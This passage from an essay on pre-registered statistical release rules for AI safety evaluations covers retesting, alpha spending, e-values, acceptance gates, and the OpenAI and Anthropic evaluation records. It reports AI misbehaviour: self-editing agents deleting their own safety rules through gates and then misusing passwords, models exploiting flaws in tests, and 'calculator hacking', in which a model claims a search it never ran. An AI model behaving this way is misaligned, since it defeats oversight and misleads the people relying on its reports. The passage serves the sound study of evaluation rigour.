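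Safe models pay for this protection. If each of ten independent tests has a power of 90%, a safe model passes them all only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. For the ransomware lab, suppose there are ten such tests, each for a different kind of harmful request, and that the model fails once in 10,000 requests on each:

| Rule for each test | Passes one test | Passes all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 failures in 2,995 | 74% | 5% |
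| At most 1 in 4,742 | 92% | 42% |
| At most 2 in 6,294 | 97% | 77% |
| At most 3 in 7,752 | 99% | 92% |

A lab that adds tests to its suite therefore has to make each test larger, or it will hold back nearly every good model. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a suite that grew to 563 tests, all of which run again after every change. If a sound system passed each test 99% of the time, independently, it would pass all 563 about once in 300 tries. At 99.9%, it would still fail the suite 43% of the time. Such a suite is practical only if nearly all of its tests give the same result every time.

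When a rule fails two out of three safe models, people start to treat a failed test as bad luck, and someone will propose releasing any model that passes nine tests out of ten. With 90% power per test, this raises a safe model's chance of release from 35% to 74%. But it also raises the chance of releasing a model that is dangerous only at hacking from about 2% to 41%, because that model can now fail the hacking test and still be released.

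Allowing one retest of each failed test would be much better. A safe model would then pass the evaluation about 90% of the time. The false-go rate could rise to almost 10%, but the lab can bring it back to 5% by setting the rate for each attempt at 2.5% and running enough trials to keep the power at 90%.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that if several tests for the same danger make their mistakes independently, their false-acceptance rates multiply, so two hacking tests that each let through 5% of dangerous models would together let through only 0.25%. If both miss the same models, the second adds no protection. A lab that loosens each test because there are two of them is assuming that their mistakes are independent.

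### Planning the attempts and the looks

The simplest remedy for retesting, the Bonferroni correction, is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and divide alpha among them. With five attempts, each gets 1%, so a model must complete 4,603 trials without a failure to pass any one of them. A model at the danger threshold then has a 4.9% chance of release over all five attempts, while one that fails once in 10,000 requests has a more than 99% chance.

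Each attempt needs fresh prompts, especially if the lab has retrained the model on its earlier failures. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents corrections for testing successive versions of medical software on the same data when new test data are scarce. The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the versions are very similar. The paper's corrections allowed substantially more of the beneficial changes to be approved than Bonferroni did, while still controlling the error rate.

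The lab can divide alpha among several planned looks at the results, which is known as alpha spending. Suppose the ransomware lab plans two looks and allots half of its 5% alpha to the first. It releases the model at the first look if there have been no failures in 3,688 trials. If there has been exactly one failure, it continues to 4,992 trials and releases the model if there are no more. A dangerous model gets through 2.5% of the time at the first look and another 2.5% at the second.

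A model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes this test about 92% of the time, the same as under the fixed rule of at most one failure in 4,742. The lab runs at most 250 more trials than under that rule, and 69% of the time it finishes more than 1,000 trials sooner. Drug trials routinely use such schedules. According to the regulators' draft guideline, presented by Bretz, Rantell and Koch in *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*, most designs that change partway through a trial need special methods to control false positives.

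### A test that can stop at any time

A lab that doesn't want to plan when to look at its results can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. The ransomware lab could compare a good model, which fails once in 10,000 requests, with one at the danger threshold, which fails once in 1,000. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999 ≈ 1.0009, since a good model is slightly more likely to produce one. Each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1. The lab releases the model when the ratio reaches 1/alpha, or 20.

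If the model never fails, this takes

ln(20) / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 3,326.8

so 3,327 trials. The fixed test needed 2,995. For the extra 332 trials, the lab gets to look after every request and to carry on after a failure. One failure costs about 2,557 more clean trials, so a model with a single failure on its record passes at trial 5,885. By then, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests has had about a 90% chance of passing.

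To see why alpha is still 5%, take a model exactly at the danger threshold. The average factor by which one trial multiplies the ratio is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × (0.0001/0.001) = 0.9999 + 0.0001 = 1

For a worse model the average is below 1, because failures are more common. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game, and no strategy for when to stop makes such a game profitable on average. If the lab stops when the ratio reaches 20 or when it runs out of prompts, the average ratio at that point is at most 1. Since the ratio is never negative, the average would exceed 1 if a dangerous model had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The chance of ever releasing such a model is therefore at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. The ratio is an example of an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and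 averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

The guess that the model fails once in 10,000 requests affects only the test's power, not the guarantee. A model that fails once in 2,000 is below the danger threshold, but its failures tend to lower the ratio faster than its clean trials raise it, so the ratio may never reach 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly designed test of this kind can be valid and still have no power.

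A lab can multiply e-values from successive batches, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. To test the same model further, it can carry the ratio over to new prompts, but resetting the ratio to 1 gives a dangerous model another 5% chance of passing. A retrained model must start again from 1, and the lab should count it as a new attempt.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to compute margins of error that stay valid while an evaluation is still running. Zhou and colleagues apply them to audits in which the auditor chooses the next test cases based on the last results. One of their null hypotheses is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group of inputs on which the model performs below a set standard. Rejecting it means that the model has passed that audit, which is good evidence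 of safety only if the auditor is skilled at finding such groups. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. The ransomware lab can't reach one that quickly, since its ratio is only 1.02 after 20 clean trials.

### Rules applied hundreds of times

Some AI systems now propose changes to their own instructions and keep those that pass a test that researchers call an acceptance gate. Choosing whether to keep each change is a small release decision. One system may face hundreds of these decisions, so it can complete the long run of repeated decisions that Neyman wrote about in an afternoon.

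*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a gate built on an e-value. The gate runs the old and new instructions on the same questions and counts only those where exactly one version is right. The e-value rises by half when the new version is right and falls by half when the old one is. At an alpha of 5%, eight wins in a row are enough to accept the new version. The tests used small Qwen models and 40 questions, and accepted changes were checked on 120 others. When there was one real improvement to find, the usual rule of keeping anything that scored higher made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30–42% of them were not improvements. The e-value gate accepted only the real improvement. However, the 5% applies to each proposed change, so a run with 100 useless proposals could still accept about five.

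Stricter gates do not always produce better systems. In the pre-registered study by Hu and Tang, none of the stricter rules beat simply keeping whatever scored higher, and on one task using an ordinary significance test lost 7 to 12 points of improvement. They also note that the test's nominal error rate no longer holds if developers pick the best of several rewrites before testing it or reuse the questions. *SAGE* (2026) reports better results with a gate that also guards against losses an average can hide. On one benchmark, it cut the rate of such losses from 36.5% to zero and ended with a higher score. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated robot in which one cautious gate rejected every update, while another accepted 31.6% of them.

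These studies mostly measure whether a system gets better at its task. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) instead examined what happens to its safeguards. They gave an AI agent four overlapping written rules, such as one against using another person's password. In most of their 411 runs, they proposed deleting one rule at a time and recorded whether the gate allowed it. When one rule is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another has almost no visible effect, so the gate's decision depends on task performance alone.

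In the password experiment, a gate that kept anything that scored higher accepted 48% of the deletions, and five of six agents lost their protection within eight rounds. A significance test at 5% accepted 4%, and all six agents stayed protected. So and colleagues then used a simulation to project what would happen over more rounds:

| Gate | Unprotected by round 8 | By round 64 | By round 200 | Accepts a real gain of 7.5 points |
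| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significance test, 5% each round | 0.5% | 21% | 79% | 10% |
| E-value test | under 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| Alpha spending across rounds | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 1% |

The significance test fails in the same way as retesting until a pass, only more slowly. The other two gates take much longer to fail, but they reject nearly all small improvements. Alpha spending also becomes stricter over time, and its chance of accepting a large gain of 27.5 points falls from 85% in the first round to 4% in round 64.

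None of the three gates helps much when a safeguard slows the agent down, because deleting it then improves the score and the test correctly detects the improvement. In a second environment, where the safeguards slowed the agent, the projected chance of losing protection by round 64 was 84% with the significance test and still 60% with alpha spending. More data made this worse. At one level of slowdown, all six agents kept their protection with 20 tasks per test and lost it with 40, because the larger test could detect the gain from deleting the safeguards.

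So and colleagues also tried an intersection-union gate, which required both a better score and evidence that harm had not risen by more than 10 percentage points. Two of six agents still lost their protection. Only about 4 of the 40 tasks in each test gave the agent a chance to do harm, so harm on those tasks could rise greatly while the overall figure stayed within the margin. A rule that requires a pass on every test still depends on each test having a suitable danger threshold.

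An agent that looks safe may have lost its backup safeguards. One gate checked for harm on every relevant task and accepted three deletions in a row from the agent's instructions. The resulting agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs. When So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, the rate was 57.5%. They recommend preventing the automatic editing from changing safety rules, or checking that the system stays safe when any one rule is removed.

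### Choices nobody planned

A lab can inflate its error rate even if it tests one model once and runs a single analysis. Suppose the ransomware lab sees one failure in 2,995 trials. Someone reads the reply and sincerely argues that the advice was too vague to help an attacker. The lab then counts zero failures and releases the model.

As with the flickering lamp, the lab has moved its cut-off after seeing the result. If it would have found a reason to excuse any single failure (too vague, an unrealistic prompt, a garbled translation), its real rule was to allow one failure in 2,995 trials. A model at the danger threshold would pass under that rule 20% of the time. The lab ran only one analysis, but its choice of analysis depended on the data.

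Most evaluations offer many such choices, including which crashed runs to drop, which prompts to treat as duplicates and which grader's scores to use. The FDA warns that analyzing even a single outcome in several ways, such as at different times or in different groups of patients, can raise the error rate if success on any one analysis counts. It asks companies to specify every analysis in advance.

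Two examples from *Masked Erosion* show how much these choices can matter. Its largest tests drew some tasks more than once, and counting each task only once would have reversed 4 of the 10 decisions to accept a deletion. In the password experiment, one safeguard told the agent to log in and then check whose account it was in. The registered definition of harm counted that check as misuse, so the safeguard on its own appeared to allow harm in about 40% of runs. When the check was not counted, the figure was 5% or less, and the safeguard was enough by itself. *Masked Erosion* reports both versions, and its main conclusions held under each.

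In one follow-up, Hu and Tang planned four runs per setting and found no significant effect on either of two tasks (p = 0.12 and 0.69). They then added four more runs, and later decided how to combine the two stages and to test in one direction only. This gave combined p-values of 0.010 and 0.033. Because they made these choices after seeing the first results, the combined p-values don't have their usual meaning, and Hu and Tang labeled them exploratory. The effect may well be real, since their main study had also found it.

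## Writing and recording the plan

Hu and Tang could label their later analyses exploratory because they had a registered plan to compare them with. A release plan should be detailed enough that two strangers applying it to the same raw data would reach the same decision without consulting each other or the lab.

Drug companies have written plans like this for decades. Under the main guideline, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH E9, 1998), a company describes the main features of its analysis in a protocol before the trial begins. It can write the more technical statistical analysis plan later, but must finish it before anyone "breaks the blind" by finding out which patients received the drug. The company must keep formal records of when it finished the plan and when the blind was broken. Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

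An AI evaluation stops being blind when someone first sees graded results. Until then, a lab can still correct its plan, for example after finding that a tenth of its runs crash.

Standards for AI evaluations cover many of the same details, but mostly for reporting afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological dangers. A report should give the number of test items, the grading method, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should also state whether the developer pre-registered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong, but a developer can apparently satisfy this item by answering no. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) offers a protocol for registering the evaluation itself. Hardly anyone does this yet. According to a software developer's funding pitch on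 Manifund, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked for pre-registrations across 635 benchmarks and found them for 0.0%.

### What the plan has to settle

The plan must first identify the system under test by naming the exact combination of model and safeguards that the lab intends to ship. A product name is too vague, because even the same version of a model behaves differently with another system prompt, filter or reasoning setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that journals reject papers that omit such details, which would take only about two sentences to report in a typical methods section. If the lab changes the model or the safeguards after the test, the result no longer applies, unless the plan lists that change as too small to matter.

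The plan also has to fix how many tries the model gets at each task. Suppose a model helps with a ransomware request once in 10,000 tries, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 danger threshold used so far. If the lab sends each request ten times and counts a failure when any reply helps, the same model fails on about 1 request in 1,000, which puts it at the threshold. Either way of counting can be reasonable, but the lab has to calculate the threshold for the method it uses.

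The budget matters just as much for tests of ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A lab can use practice tasks to find out how large a budget its model can make use of, then register that figure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) likewise places elicitation experiments in the design stage.

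Grading rules have to cover successes that nobody expected. In a customer-service test that Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but failed the test as written. A model can also pass by cheating. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. The estimate was about 13 hours when METR counted every success, and about 6 hours when it left out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. If a lab had set its release cut-off at 10 hours, the choice of whether to count those successes would have decided whether it released the model.

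Dropping broken runs can hide failures. Suppose the ransomware lab uses the rule that allows one failure in 4,742 trials, and drops any run that times out. A reply that explains an attack is longer than a refusal, so it may time out more often. If half of the harmful replies time out, a model at the danger threshold passes 31% of the time instead of 5%. Resending those requests does not fix this, because the second reply will usually be a refusal. The lab can safely resend a request only if it can confirm from its logs that the request never reached the model.

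Any other broken run should count as a failure. Clinical statisticians follow a similar principle, called intention to treat, by keeping every patient in the analysis, including those who stopped taking the drug. Counting broken runs as failures makes a model less likely to pass if the equipment is unreliable. If 1 run in 5,000 breaks for reasons unrelated to the reply, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes 58% of the time instead of 92%.

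The lab should write the analysis code before the evaluation and register it with the plan. The code should take the raw results and print an action, even when the test is inconclusive, for example because the grader was faulty. In that case, the default is to hold the model back.

Finally, the plan needs rules for amendments. Before anyone has seen a grade, the lab can change anything as long as it records the date and the reason. If someone finds a mistake after that, the lab can protect its alpha by acting on the correction only if it turns a release into a hold. A correction that turns a hold into a release may be just as valid, but the lab should confirm it with a new test.

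### A specimen plan

The plan below is for an imaginary model, Heron 3. The plan keeps the danger threshold of 1 in 1,000 and allows two attempts. A "hash" is a short digital fingerprint of a file.

| Item | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Whether to release Heron 3 to the public |
| Danger threshold | Real help with 1 in 1,000 ransomware requests |
| System | The model file with the registered hash, system prompt 12, input filter 4, high reasoning setting, no tools |
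| Requests | 5,650 per attempt. Outside security specialists write each one separately, without shared templates. The lab receives them only after registering this plan. |
| Elicitation | Writers may spend an hour on each request and try drafts on Heron 2, but not on Heron 3. Heron 3 gets one try at each, with up to 20,000 tokens. |
| Grading | A registered grader model flags suspicious replies, and two specialists read each one. A flagged reply counts as a failure unless both judge, using the registered definition and examples, that it would not help an attacker. |
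| Grader check | The lab mixes in 300 replies that specialists have already identified as real help. The grading process must catch all 300. |
| Broken runs | Resend a request if the log shows that it never reached the model. Count any other incomplete reply as a failure. |
| Exclusions | None |
| Analysis | The script with the registered hash runs the grader check first, and counts failures only if the process passes. |
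| 0 or 1 failures | Release the tested system. |
| 2 or more failures | Hold. The lab may retrain the model and make one more attempt with new requests. After a second failed attempt, this plan permits no release. |
| Grader check failed | Inconclusive. Hold, and keep the failure count sealed. The lab may repair the grading once and regrade the same replies with 300 new known failures. If the process fails again, the attempt has failed. |
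| Amendments | Before anyone sees a grade: any, with date and reason. Afterwards: only corrections that turn a release into a hold. |
| Error rates | Alpha 5% over both attempts. Power 89% on the first attempt for a model that fails once in 10,000 requests, if grading works and no runs break. |

Each attempt has 5,650 requests, rather than the 4,742 needed for a single attempt with perfect grading. The plan divides its 5% alpha between two attempts, and it allows for a grading process that misses 1 failure in 100. A model at the danger threshold would then show a failure rate of 0.00099, and its chance of at most one failure is

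0.99901⁵⁶⁵⁰ + 5,650 × 0.00099 × 0.99901⁵⁶⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0037 + 0.0208 = 0.0245

Over two attempts, an unsafe model has at most a 4.9% chance of release. If the grading process misses more than 1 failure in 100, the model is more likely to pass, but the check against 300 known failures will probably expose the faulty process. A process that misses exactly 1 in 100 finds all 300 only 4.9% of the time, and worse processes do so less often. This protection depends on the known failures resembling those Heron 3 would produce. If they all came from Heron 2, and Heron 3 helps attackers in subtler ways, passing the check is only weak evidence that the process would detect Heron 3's failures.

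The check can also reject a good grading process. One that misses 1 failure in 1,000 will fail the check 26% of the time, so the plan allows one repair.

Before registering its plan, a lab can test whether the plan is complete by giving it to two people who did not write it, along with a few made-up result files, and comparing their decisions. One file might contain a single clear failure and one reply that stops mid-sentence. Under the Heron plan, the incomplete reply counts as a failure, so both readers should write "hold". They are most likely to disagree about what counts as real help, and the lab can add each disputed case to its definition as an example.

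### OpenAI's registered forecasts

OpenAI registered many of these details for a study of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, although it registered forecasts rather than a release rule. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded those replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The forecast was the share of bad replies.

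On March 6, the team registered its forecasts on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, together with three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast better than the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2.
- It would forecast better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This comparison was possible for 9 of the 20 categories.
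- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

The registration also fixed the scoring method and the period for measuring the real rates, from 7 to 21 days after release. Each forecast was scored on how improbable it made the number of bad replies the team later counted.

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. It did not change the hypotheses, categories, measurement period or statistical tests. The measurement period had ended more than three weeks earlier, but by the team's account none of its members looked at the results until April 21. ICH E9 permits this sort of change, since the blind was still in place. Outsiders can check the filing date in the registry, but they have to trust the team about when it first looked at the results.

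Once they had seen the results, Williams and colleagues found two errors in what they had registered. They had made a mistake in computing the Challenging Prompts estimates, and had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricating facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. The team reported the p-values at each stage:

| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
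| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Correcting one mistyped number raised the first p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The simulation had forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts at a rate of 127.2 per 100,000, and the real rate was 322.3. The forecast was closer to the real rate than the mistyped 74, but much further from it than the correct figure of 267.7. The study therefore does not support the claim that the simulation beats the assumption of unchanged rates.

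The simulation's win over Challenging Prompts was narrow. The test assumes that, if neither method is better, the difference in scores for each category is equally likely to favor either one. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the winners. In 24 of them, the simulation's average advantage was at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 24/512 ≈ 0.047. Two more such assignments would have pushed it above 5%. Williams and colleagues state that this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

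The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three launches, two of which the team analyzed after the fact. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and Challenging Prompts in 2 of 4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, where the test had recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not predict a change.

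The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the behavior actually became about three times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

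The test for new kinds of misbehavior came closest to what Neyman described. The team assumed that its audit would find any new behavior that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most 10 such behaviors. It divided an alpha of 5% among them, or 0.5% each. A behavior expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so the test could rule out rates above 20 in 700,000, or 1 in 35,000. The audit found nothing new. The weak point is the assumption that the audit would have noticed a new behavior. The main evidence for this is that a similar audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

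None of this required OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the simulated rates as mainly a check for worrying changes. The company would have investigated further if there had been "more substantial deterioration" in the most important categories, but it did not define how much deterioration that meant or what it would have done after investigating.

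To turn the forecasts into a release rule, OpenAI would have needed a cut-off for each category, with an allowance for errors in the simulation. Suppose it had promised not to release the model if more than 20 in 100,000 replies encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence. The simulated rate was 10.6, so GPT-5.4 would have passed, even though the real rate was 32.1.

Williams and colleagues describe the March 6 registration of their forecasts as preceding the release, but the system card is dated March 5, and Fortune (2026) reported the model's rollout that day. This discrepancy hardly affects the forecasts, which concerned traffic starting on March 12. But a release rule registered the day after the release would be useless, so a lab should record the exact times of registration and release.

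### Recording a plan with sensitive details

The Heron lab can't publish its requests, because some may work as attacks on other models and Heron 3's successors could learn the answers from them. Other evaluations involve more dangerous information, such as which steps in making a pathogen the testers consider hardest. A lab can still commit to a plan that it keeps partly or wholly private.

One way is to publish a cryptographic hash of the plan. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters for the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The lab posts the string before the test and the plan afterwards, so anyone can check that the plan's hash matches the posted string.

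If the hidden part is easy to guess, an outsider can hash every possibility and see which one matches. Finding a secret cut-off between 0 and 50 failures would take at most 51 tries. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. It then reveals the string along with the plan.

A matching hash proves that the lab had this exact file when it posted the string. The date should come from an independent registry, because a lab could backdate a post on its own website. The hash can't prove that the lab hadn't already run the test, or that it had no other plans. A lab could post 20 hashes, one for each cut-off from 0 to 19, and later reveal whichever plan suits the result. Nobody outside the lab can judge the plan until the lab reveals the file, and a lab that dislikes its result may never do so. If the lab publicly promised that it had only one plan for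 the model and set a date for publishing it, outsiders could at least see whether it had failed to publish.

A lab can also deposit the full plan with a third party, such as a government AI institute or an auditor. The third party can read the plan before the test, point out gaps, and later confirm whether the lab's decision followed from it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for reports, where the developer leaves out the sensitive details, gives them to an independent body, and publishes that body's statement. If the third party also keeps the test requests and releases them only after it has the plan, it can confirm that the lab did not run those requests beforehand, though the lab may have practiced on similar ones. The public has to trust that the third party is competent and independent, so a deposit with the lab's own law firm would prove little beyond the plan's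 date.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the strength of a claim in a research paper should depend on who can examine the evidence. Public evidence would give a claim full support, and confidential review would give it strong but qualified support. If not even confidential reviewers can see the evidence, the claim could not justify a release. By that standard, a hash of the plan is not enough if nobody outside the lab will ever read the plan itself.

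For most evaluations, the lab can publish the rules and keep only the test items private. Almost everything in the Heron plan could be public, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that the lab allows one failure in 5,650 requests. Outsiders could then calculate the error rates before the test and object if they thought the danger threshold was too high. They still could not tell whether the requests were realistic, or whether 5,000 of them were variations on the same question.

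The lab can hash each request separately, with its own random string, and publish the list of hashes along with the rules. After the evaluation, an outside reviewer picks 100 requests at random, and the lab shows the reviewer those requests and Heron 3's replies. The hashes prove that the lab did not replace any of the 100 requests after seeing the results, and the reviewer can judge how hard the requests are. The hashes cannot verify the replies, because the lab produced those after publishing the hashes. To check the replies, the reviewer would have to send the requests to the model again, and might get different answers.

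## Applying the rule, and what labs have done when results were awkward

Suppose the lab has registered its plan for Heron 3 and sent the model 5,650 requests, and the model gave real help twice. Under the plan, the lab must hold back a model that fails twice. Some of the staff will find this absurd, because the failure rate is about 1 in 2,800, well below the danger threshold of 1 in 1,000, and one of the two replies is so muddled that a beginner might not have been able to use it.

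The lab knew such results could occur when it chose the rule. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail the test about 11% of the time. The lab accepted this so that a model at the danger threshold would pass an attempt only about 2.5% of the time. That figure assumes the lab will withhold a model that fails twice. If it would release such a model, the figure is 8.3%.

Like Neyman with his flight insurance, the staff can be sure that Heron 3 is safe and still hold it back while they retrain and retest it.

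Results can also be surprisingly good. Suppose Heron 3 never fails, but in the same week an engineer gets it to write working ransomware with a trick that none of the test requests used. The plan allows release, but the lab can still hold the model without weakening its guarantee, because alpha only limits how often the lab releases dangerous models. The lab would weaken the guarantee if it released a model that the plan required it to hold.

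### Deviations before and after the results

Labs will sometimes depart from their plans. How a deviation affects the false-go rate depends on whether the people who chose it already knew the results, and on whether it could push the decision toward or away from release.

If a power failure destroys 1,000 of Heron 3's replies before anyone has graded them, the lab can send 1,000 new requests and the false-go rate stays at 2.5%. If it instead grades only the remaining 4,650 replies and keeps the same cut-off, the rate rises to 5.6% because the test is smaller. The lab can calculate this new rate because the change did not depend on the results. It could also lower the rate to 1% by allowing no failures.

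A change made after the grades are known is still safe if it can only make release harder. Anthropic made such a change with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In a two-day trial, people who used a version of the model without safeguards to draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the cut-off for its stricter "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft was 2.8 times. Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The trial results supported this caution, since the group with the model averaged 63%, give or take 13 points, and a score of 70% would have reached the cut-off.

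A lab can misjudge whether a change makes release harder. If it throws out a failed attempt as unreliable and gives the model an extra one, it makes release more likely, even though it may feel it is being thorough. Under the Heron rule, a model at the danger threshold has a 7.2% chance of release with three attempts, compared with 4.9% with the planned two.

Changes do damage when they make release easier after the results are in. Suppose someone disputes every failure and the lab agrees half the time. This has the same effect as a grader that misses half of all failures. A model at the danger threshold then passes the first attempt 23% of the time.

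| What the lab does | Chance that a model at the danger threshold passes the first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Follows the plan | 2.5% |
| Loses 1,000 ungraded replies and replaces them | 2.5% |
| Loses 1,000 ungraded replies and does not replace them | 5.6% |
| Adds failures that it finds after the grading | 2.5% or less |
| Excuses one failure whenever that would allow release | 8.3% |
| Argues against every failure and succeeds half the time | 23% |

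Some of the excuses will be correct. The muddled reply may have been useless, and Heron 3 may be a good model that was unlucky. In that case it has an 89% chance of passing the second attempt, so following the rule will usually mean only a delay and another 5,650 requests.

### Two rules that stopped a project

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) describes a study that followed its own stopping rule. A small language model read written requirements for machines and proposed what each sensor measures and with which sign. The wrong sign can make a control system amplify errors it should correct. A separate program with fixed rules decided whether to release each proposal.

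İşcan fixed the criterion before anyone wrote the test tasks. The result would count as "supported" if the data ruled out a false-release rate above 5%, as "refuted" if they showed that the rate was above 5%, and otherwise as "inconclusive". He amended the plan after an independent review, before there were any data. The program then released 83 proposals, all of them correct, which put the upper limit on the false-release rate at 3.5%.

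In a follow-up with 252 new tasks, the program released 146 proposals, one of which was wrong. The upper limit fell to 3.2%, but the false release triggered the follow-up's own pre-registered stopping rule, so İşcan paused the campaign. The program had missed a contradiction in a clause that referred back to a sensor as "that same head". İşcan reported the fault without patching the program.

The criterion could treat a worse result more favorably than a better one. To avoid relying on results from too few machines, İşcan had decided that a result would be inconclusive if all the false releases came from the same machine. The follow-up had only one false release, which always meets this condition, so it counted as inconclusive. Two false releases from different machines would not have met the condition, and with an upper limit of about 4.2%, the result would have counted as "supported". A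 lab can find such faults in advance by trying its rule on made-up results and checking that a worse result never leads to a more favorable decision.

Biogen had far more at stake than anyone pausing a study of written tasks when it tested aducanumab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The plan included a futility rule, under which Biogen would stop early if the projected chance of success was below 20%. The projection was below that limit when about half the patients had had time to finish 18 months of treatment, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

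In October 2019, Biogen announced different results from a larger dataset, which included data collected up to the stop. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE (p = 0.012), but slightly more in ENGAGE. The futility calculation had pooled the two trials, wrongly assuming that the drug would work about equally well in both. Biogen argued that more patients in EMERGE had received the full dose for long enough, and applied for approval. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 on the separate grounds that it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

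Overriding a futility rule does not by itself raise a useless drug's chance of passing above the final tests' error rates, as long as those rates were calculated without relying on the rule, because a futility stop can only lower that chance. Biogen's greater problem was that it relied on one trial and explained away the other. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring a useless drug, both will do so 0.06% of the time, but at least one will do so 4.9% of the time. Biogen's explanation may have been right, but it came after the results, and only a new trial could have tested it properly.

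### Anthropic's moving thresholds

Among AI developers, Anthropic has the longest public record of changing its own thresholds. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to a decision rule for one danger, that a model could survive and spread on its own. Anthropic would give the model a set of tasks and count a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts. Solving half the tasks would trigger stricter safeguards.

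In May 2024, Anthropic's evaluation report treated this figure as a "yellow line", or early warning. An outside critic objected that Anthropic could not turn a binding threshold into a warning without amending the policy. No model had reached the figure, so the objection had no practical effect at the time. The critic withdrew it in October, having concluded that the policy was ambiguous about whether the figure was the point at which the safeguards became necessary or a buffer set well below that point. Careful readers therefore disagreed about what Anthropic had to do if a model reached the figure, even though it was the most precise number in the policy.

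On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the first version, all of which it admitted in October 2024:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
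- The evaluations in one domain were not designed to show that the model was far enough below the danger level. The policy required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

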